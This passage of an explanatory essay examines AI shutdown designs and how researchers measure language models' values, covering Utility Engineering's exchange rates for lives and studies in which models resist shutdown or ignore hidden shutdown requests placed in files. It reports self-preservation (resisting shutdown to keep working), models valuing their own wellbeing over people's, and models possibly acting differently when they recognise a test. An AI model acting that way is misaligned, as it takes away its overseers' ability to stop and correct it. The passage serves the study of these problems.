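Thresholds on the chance of obeying also cause problems. If the robot ignores any single drop in that chance smaller than one in a million, a thousand such drops can add up to almost one in a thousand. If it instead treats every chance above 99.9999% as certainty, it violates the independence axiom. It will accept a drop from 100% to 99.99995% to finish a task. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot gets its chosen option or disobeys for certain. The chances of obeying are then 50% without the task and 49.999975%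 with it. Both are below the threshold, so the robot now chooses the higher chance and gives up the task.

Another reply is to require less checking. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate the requirements. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually stops, and no general method can predict whether programs stop. An agent that had to be certain about every machine it built could therefore check forever. Nayebi shows that checking becomes practical if it covers only a fixed number of steps. The formal result concerns agents whose chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, but random trials can't distinguish zero from one in a trillion in any reasonable time. In practice, a bounded check also relies on a threshold, and it leaves later steps unexamined.

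Benavoli and colleagues defend infinite priority mainly by limiting it to shutdown. Rules such as "do not kill" or "be harmless" are hard to interpret and have uncertain effects, whereas an instruction to shut down is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. For example, it is safe to switch off an aeroplane's autopilot if a qualified pilot is on board, and a system without a human operator can go into a fail-safe state.

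Even a clear command can fail to arrive, so clarity alone doesn't remove the problem of tiny probabilities. The problem doesn't arise in their model because the robot chooses directly whether to be on or off. A designer could avoid it in real systems by giving absolute priority only to how the robot responds to a command it has received. The robot fetching tea could then take the shorter route. But, as with utility indifference, it would have no reason to maintain its receiver or to make sure that the machines it builds can stop. The designer could give these tasks a finite weight, but would then have to decide how much extra building time to accept to raise the probability of a safe stop by one in a thousand.

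## Exchange rates and shutdown tests in language models

The shutdown designs discussed so far start from an explicit utility function, but developers don't write one for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They train it on text and on ratings of its answers, so researchers have to infer from its choices how it weighs one outcome against another.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. Its best-known claim is that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such an exchange rate passes the invariance test, although a ratio of the underlying utilities doesn't. But the rate changes a great deal with the wording of the question.

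### Forced choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a language model pairs of these descriptions as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

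In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report collecting 20 answers to each comparison, ten with the outcomes in each order. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only 8,965 and concentrated on pairs that looked close.

They then fitted a random-utility model, which is a statistical description of a chooser who makes errors. In the version they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). At every comparison, the chooser draws a fresh utility for each outcome from a normal distribution and picks the outcome with the higher draw. The chance of picking x over y is then

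Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The chance is 50% if the averages are equal and rises towards 100% as μ(x) moves further above μ(y).

Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers correctly predicted 92.0% of its preferences in comparisons not used in the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. More capable language models were more decisive, and their preferences formed cycles less often (in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models).

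Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference it often picked A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. GPT-4o, for example, always picked A when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it had a firm preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the order effect as a way to express indifference, because the fitted utilities predicted better after the two orders were averaged.

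However, an agent that couldn't rank the car against a whole range of sums might answer the same way. Raising the $3,000 to $3,100 would help separate the two explanations, since an exactly indifferent agent should then take the money. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders, the car would have no single price.

### A unit without a zero

Errors give meaning to the differences between a language model's fitted utilities because the typical error serves as a unit, much as the human's mistakes could in the off-switch game. Suppose every comparison involves the same amount of error. If the model picks x over y 84% of the time, the gap between their utilities is one standard deviation of the error, and if it picks x 97.7% of the time, the gap is two.

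Nothing similar sets the zero. If we add 100 to every average utility, each gap stays the same, and so does each predicted frequency. The fitted utilities are therefore on an interval scale. (Mazeika and colleagues describe utilities as unique up to monotonic transformations, which means that any numbers in the same order would do. This is true if we know only which outcomes a language model prefers, but frequencies carry more information.)

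Ratios of gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the errors. A logistic curve, another common choice, turns frequencies of 84% and 97.7% into gaps with a ratio of about 2.25, instead of 2 under the normal curve. In principle, the data can show which curve is right. If a language model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time, the normal curve predicts that it will pick x over z 97.7% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 96.6%. Twenty answers are too few to distinguish these predictions, but combining answers from many pairs might be enough.

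Even with the right curve, the gaps between fitted utilities may differ from the gaps implied by choices among lotteries. A program might try to save the most lives on average but compare large numbers badly, confusing 100 with 110 as often as 10 with 11. Its errors depend on the ratio between two numbers, so its fitted utilities follow the logarithm of the number of lives, and the step from 1 life to 10 equals the step from 10 to 100. Its choices among lotteries imply that the second step is ten times as large as the first, because it adds 90 lives instead of 9. The program will usually prefer a coin toss between saving 1 person and saving 100 to saving 10 for certain, while an agent with a logarithmic von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function would be indifferent.

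The two methods agree when the fitted utility of every lottery equals the expected value of the fitted utilities of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this condition with explicit lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and with uncertain events that had no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of a Democratic win should be an average over the possible candidates.

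In both cases, the average discrepancy was smaller for more capable language models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.87 for explicit lotteries and −0.68 for the others. These correlations show a trend towards expected utility, but not that the remaining discrepancy is small enough to use fitted gaps in place of choices among lotteries.

Lotteries may not supply a stable unit for these systems either. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that language models' risky choices changed when outcomes with the same probabilities were described as losses instead of gains. In a check on three models, conversational paraphrases produced the same average shift as the original templates. An indifference probability measured with one description may therefore not hold with the other.

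### Exchange rates and ratios of utilities

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of a good, such as the number of people in a country who survive a terminal illness. For each good X, they fitted the curve

U_X(n) = a_X·ln n + b_X

and then looked for quantities of two goods that had the same utility. Suppose n lives in country X have utility 2 + ln n, and m lives in country Y have utility 1 + ln m. If the two are equal, ln m − ln n = 1, so m/n is e, or about 2.7. One life in X is then as good as 2.7 lives in Y. The table shows what happens to this rate when we rescale both curves.

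| Scale | One life in X | One life in Y | Ratio of utilities | Lives in Y as good as one in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Add 10 | 12 | 11 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| Subtract 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.7 |
| Multiply by 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |

The exchange rate stays the same because rescaling changes the utilities on both sides equally. So "one life in X is as good as 2.7 lives in Y" can accurately report an agent's preferences, but whether "a life in X has twice the utility of a life in Y" is true depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale.

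An exchange rate is unchanged by more transformations than a ratio of differences is, because any transformation of utility that preserves order leaves it the same. If we replace each utility U with e^U, the curves become 7.4n and 2.7m, and the rate is still 2.7. But this transformation would change how the agent ranks lotteries, so we can't infer from the rate alone how the agent handles risk, or how much better it finds saving ten people than saving one.

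If the logarithmic curves have different slopes, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. Suppose m lives in Y had utility 1 + 2·ln m instead. One life in X would then be as good as about 1.6 in Y, but 100 lives in X would be as good as only about 16 in Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one figure, which hides any such change. The curves also give saving nobody a utility of minus infinity. Saving nobody is the obvious baseline for "ten times as good", but no ratio measured from it would be finite.

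The published chart for GPT-4o sets the value of a life in Japan at 1. Nigeria ranks highest, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil and China. Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States rank below Japan, with a life in the United States valued at roughly a tenth of one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared outcomes in which particular individuals receive quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They conclude that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people. These rates are hard to interpret because QALYs are measured on a scale from being dead to full health, and neither state has an obvious equivalent for GPT-4o.

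A critic who tried a smaller version of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini also found that the model valued a QALY for "you" much less when the prompt added that "you" were an AI assistant. GPT-4o may therefore not have read "you" as an AI.

### The same question in other words

The critic also reran the experiment on lives with the code that Mazeika and colleagues had released. In the original experiment, the model chooses which of two observations implies a better state of the world, without being told what happens to the people in the other option. The critic added this information. For example, 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die in one option, while 600 Christians die and 500 Muslims survive in the other. The table gives the value of one life in each group according to GPT-4o's answers.

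| Group | Value set at 1 | Original wording | Explicit wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Japan | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States | Japan | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | Atheists | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | Atheists | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the explicit wording, one Japanese life was as good as 1.7 American lives, down from 6.2 with the original wording. The published figure was about ten, so the original wording did not reproduce it exactly. The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between them shrank.

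The critic suggested that language models treat each option in the original question as news. News that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is simply good. The same news from the United States also implies that someone there had malaria, which is surprising and perhaps worrying. A model can therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing an American life less. As with the desserts, the answer depends on an unstated baseline, in this case what the model would otherwise have expected.

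*Utility Engineering*'s lead author replied that the researchers had meant the options as news relative to an assumed baseline, and that making the alternative explicit describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ. The lead author also disputed the malaria example, because people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, and reported that the sizes hardly changed when the prompt said that the people "would otherwise die". But the lead author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that the rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering.

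In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not impose a shared baseline. For example, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer may assign a low utility to news of a cure. They report that this causes little distortion in practice.

The lead author's reply is a fair defence of the numbers, but it weakens the claim about lives. A rate of ten to one may mean that GPT-4o is really indifferent between two pieces of news, but it doesn't necessarily show how GPT-4o values the people in them. The critic seems right that the sizes of the rates are unreliable, but the order of the groups was the same with both wordings and still needs explaining.

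Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities were robust. They translated the questions into six other languages, varied the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and put the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

But exchange rates can change a lot while such correlations stay high, because small gaps in utility become large ratios. Suppose utilities run from −3 to 3 and both countries' curves have a slope of 0.2. A gap of 0.36 between the curves gives an exchange rate of about 6, and a gap of 0.11 gives about 1.7. Shifting a few outcomes by 0.25, the difference between those gaps, would barely affect a correlation over hundreds of outcomes.

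### Newer models

In October 2025 a blogger used a similar method on newer language models and found that the results varied widely between models. GPT-5's answers implied that a white life was worth about a twentieth of a life of any other race, with the other races valued nearly equally. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a white life was worth an eighth of a black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Grok 4 Fast's answers implied roughly equal values for all the groups. The criticism of the original wording applies to these figures too.

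The results for immigrants suggest that exchange rates depend heavily on the label. GPT-5 valued "undocumented immigrants" about as much as legal immigrants, but valued legal immigrants about 11 times as much as "illegal aliens". "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, so no set of values for people's lives can fit both figures, and at least some of these rates seem to measure reactions to a phrase.

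Research on other moral questions has run into the same difficulty. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicates the difference but attributes it to safety refusals by GPT-4o. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o chose the sacrifice in 99% to 100% of its answers, as the reasoning models did. With some other wordings, reasoning models chose it in only 43% or 71% of answers.

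These results don't test exchange rates directly, but they are a reason to measure a rate with several wordings before attributing it to a model.

### How often models resist shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues also studied the utility that language models assign to changes in their own preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes reverses, and measured the severity of each reversal by the present gap in utility between the outcomes. Their "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the severity of a reversal and its utility. The score fell as models became more capable, because the more capable models tended to assign lower utility to severe reversals.

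This correlation doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. But it doesn't show how much a model would give up to prevent a reversal, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't indicate active resistance.

Other researchers observe what models do when they are told they will be shut down. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of cases.

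When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over all others.

In a follow-up, DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly what complying involved, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that a more capable system would replace the model. An agent resisting in order to survive would have little reason to stop after hearing that, so the original resistance probably had more to do with unclear or conflicting instructions. Thorstad adds that the study covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

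In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven newer models on a wider range of tasks. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and asked each model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. The recordings came from two collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations with software developers.

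With 50 recordings from each source, six kinds of request and ten insertion points, this came to 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2 (3.6% of tests), followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench Verified (0.8%).

The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a shutdown request in files or data that the agent was reading. The agent should ignore these hidden requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

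| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Hidden requests that stopped the model, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23% when it couldn't check who was asking. Its attitude to continuing to run presumably didn't change, and it also ignored 31 of the 32 hidden requests, so much of its non-compliance may have been caution about the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests, but also with most of the hidden ones.

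Doubt about the source can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A separate AI system classified the reasons the models gave. In about 26% of the SWE-chat cases it classified, the model put its task first. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, apparently by mistake, and the scoring counted this as non-compliance.

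Compliance also depended on the kind of request. On SWE-chat, the models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain requests to stop but only 0.3% of messages saying that the task had been cancelled. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain requests.

### Why a frequency is not a value

These rates can help a developer decide whether a model is safe to deploy, but they do not measure how much a model values running. The models in Biyani and colleagues' tests lost nothing by refusing a request. According to Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running, however slightly, will reliably resist shutdown if it loses nothing by resisting. An agent with no preference would resist half the time if it chose at random between complying and refusing.

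An agent's errors also affect the exchange rate. Suppose three agents earn points for their work, and each can lower its chance of shutdown by 10 percentage points without giving up any points. The table applies a random-utility model to these agents and gives the typical error as a standard deviation.

| Agent | Value of staying on, in points | Typical error, in points | How often it resists for free | Price at which it is indifferent, in points |
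|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 99.9% | 3 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 62% | 3 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 69% | 10 |

A and B place the same value on running, but B resists shutdown much less often because it makes more errors. C values running more than three times as much as A does, yet it also resists less often than A. We can learn these values only by finding out what each agent would give up to keep running.

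### A test that would measure value

Researchers could charge for resistance in a simulated task where nothing important is at stake. The model would have an openly priced option to pay k points, out of points it has already earned, to lower the chance of shutdown by δ. It would lose those points whether or not the shutdown happened. If staying on is worth V points more than being shut down, and each point is worth the same, the model should pay whenever k is less than δ × V. (The condition for costly resistance in Soares and colleagues' model is different because there only an agent that avoids shutdown bears the cost.)

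The researchers would vary k until the model gave up the points half the time. If it did so at 3 points for a reduction of 10 percentage points in the chance of shutdown, V would be 30. V is a ratio of differences in utility, the gain from staying on divided by the gain from one more point. The researchers could estimate the size of the model's errors from how sharply it became less likely to give up the points as the number required rose.

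Changing δ would test whether the model has a stable V. A model that will sacrifice up to 3 points for a reduction of 10 percentage points should sacrifice up to 6 for 20 and 12 for 40. If its limit stayed at 3 points regardless of the reduction, no single V would fit its choices.

Some of V may come from work that the model expects to finish. Suppose it would earn 25 more points by staying on. The researchers could repeat the test but promise that another system will finish the work and that the model will still get those points. If V then fell from 30 to 5, most of the model's preference for staying on came from the points, and only 5 points' worth had other sources.

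Researchers could also compare a shutdown that happens by chance with one that an operator requests. If the model would give up as many as 3 points to avoid the first but wouldn't resist the second even if resisting lost it no points, it would treat overriding the request as at least as bad as losing 3 points. Thorstad's argument depends on how much weight an agent gives to people's wishes, and this result would set a lower limit on that weight for the model.

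A model that never spent any points would give only an upper limit on V, which would depend on the smallest number of points required and the largest reduction offered in the test. The points would also have to matter to the model, which researchers could check by letting it spend them on something unrelated to shutdown, such as protecting a file it needs.

Researchers would need to repeat the whole test with different wordings, because a price that varied with wording as much as the exchange rates for lives did would not reveal a stable value. Models might also behave differently if they recognised the test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a test as an evaluation when it came from real developer conversations, so these would be a good place to insert the offer. But a price list for avoiding shutdown would look odd in any conversation and might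 make a model suspect a test.
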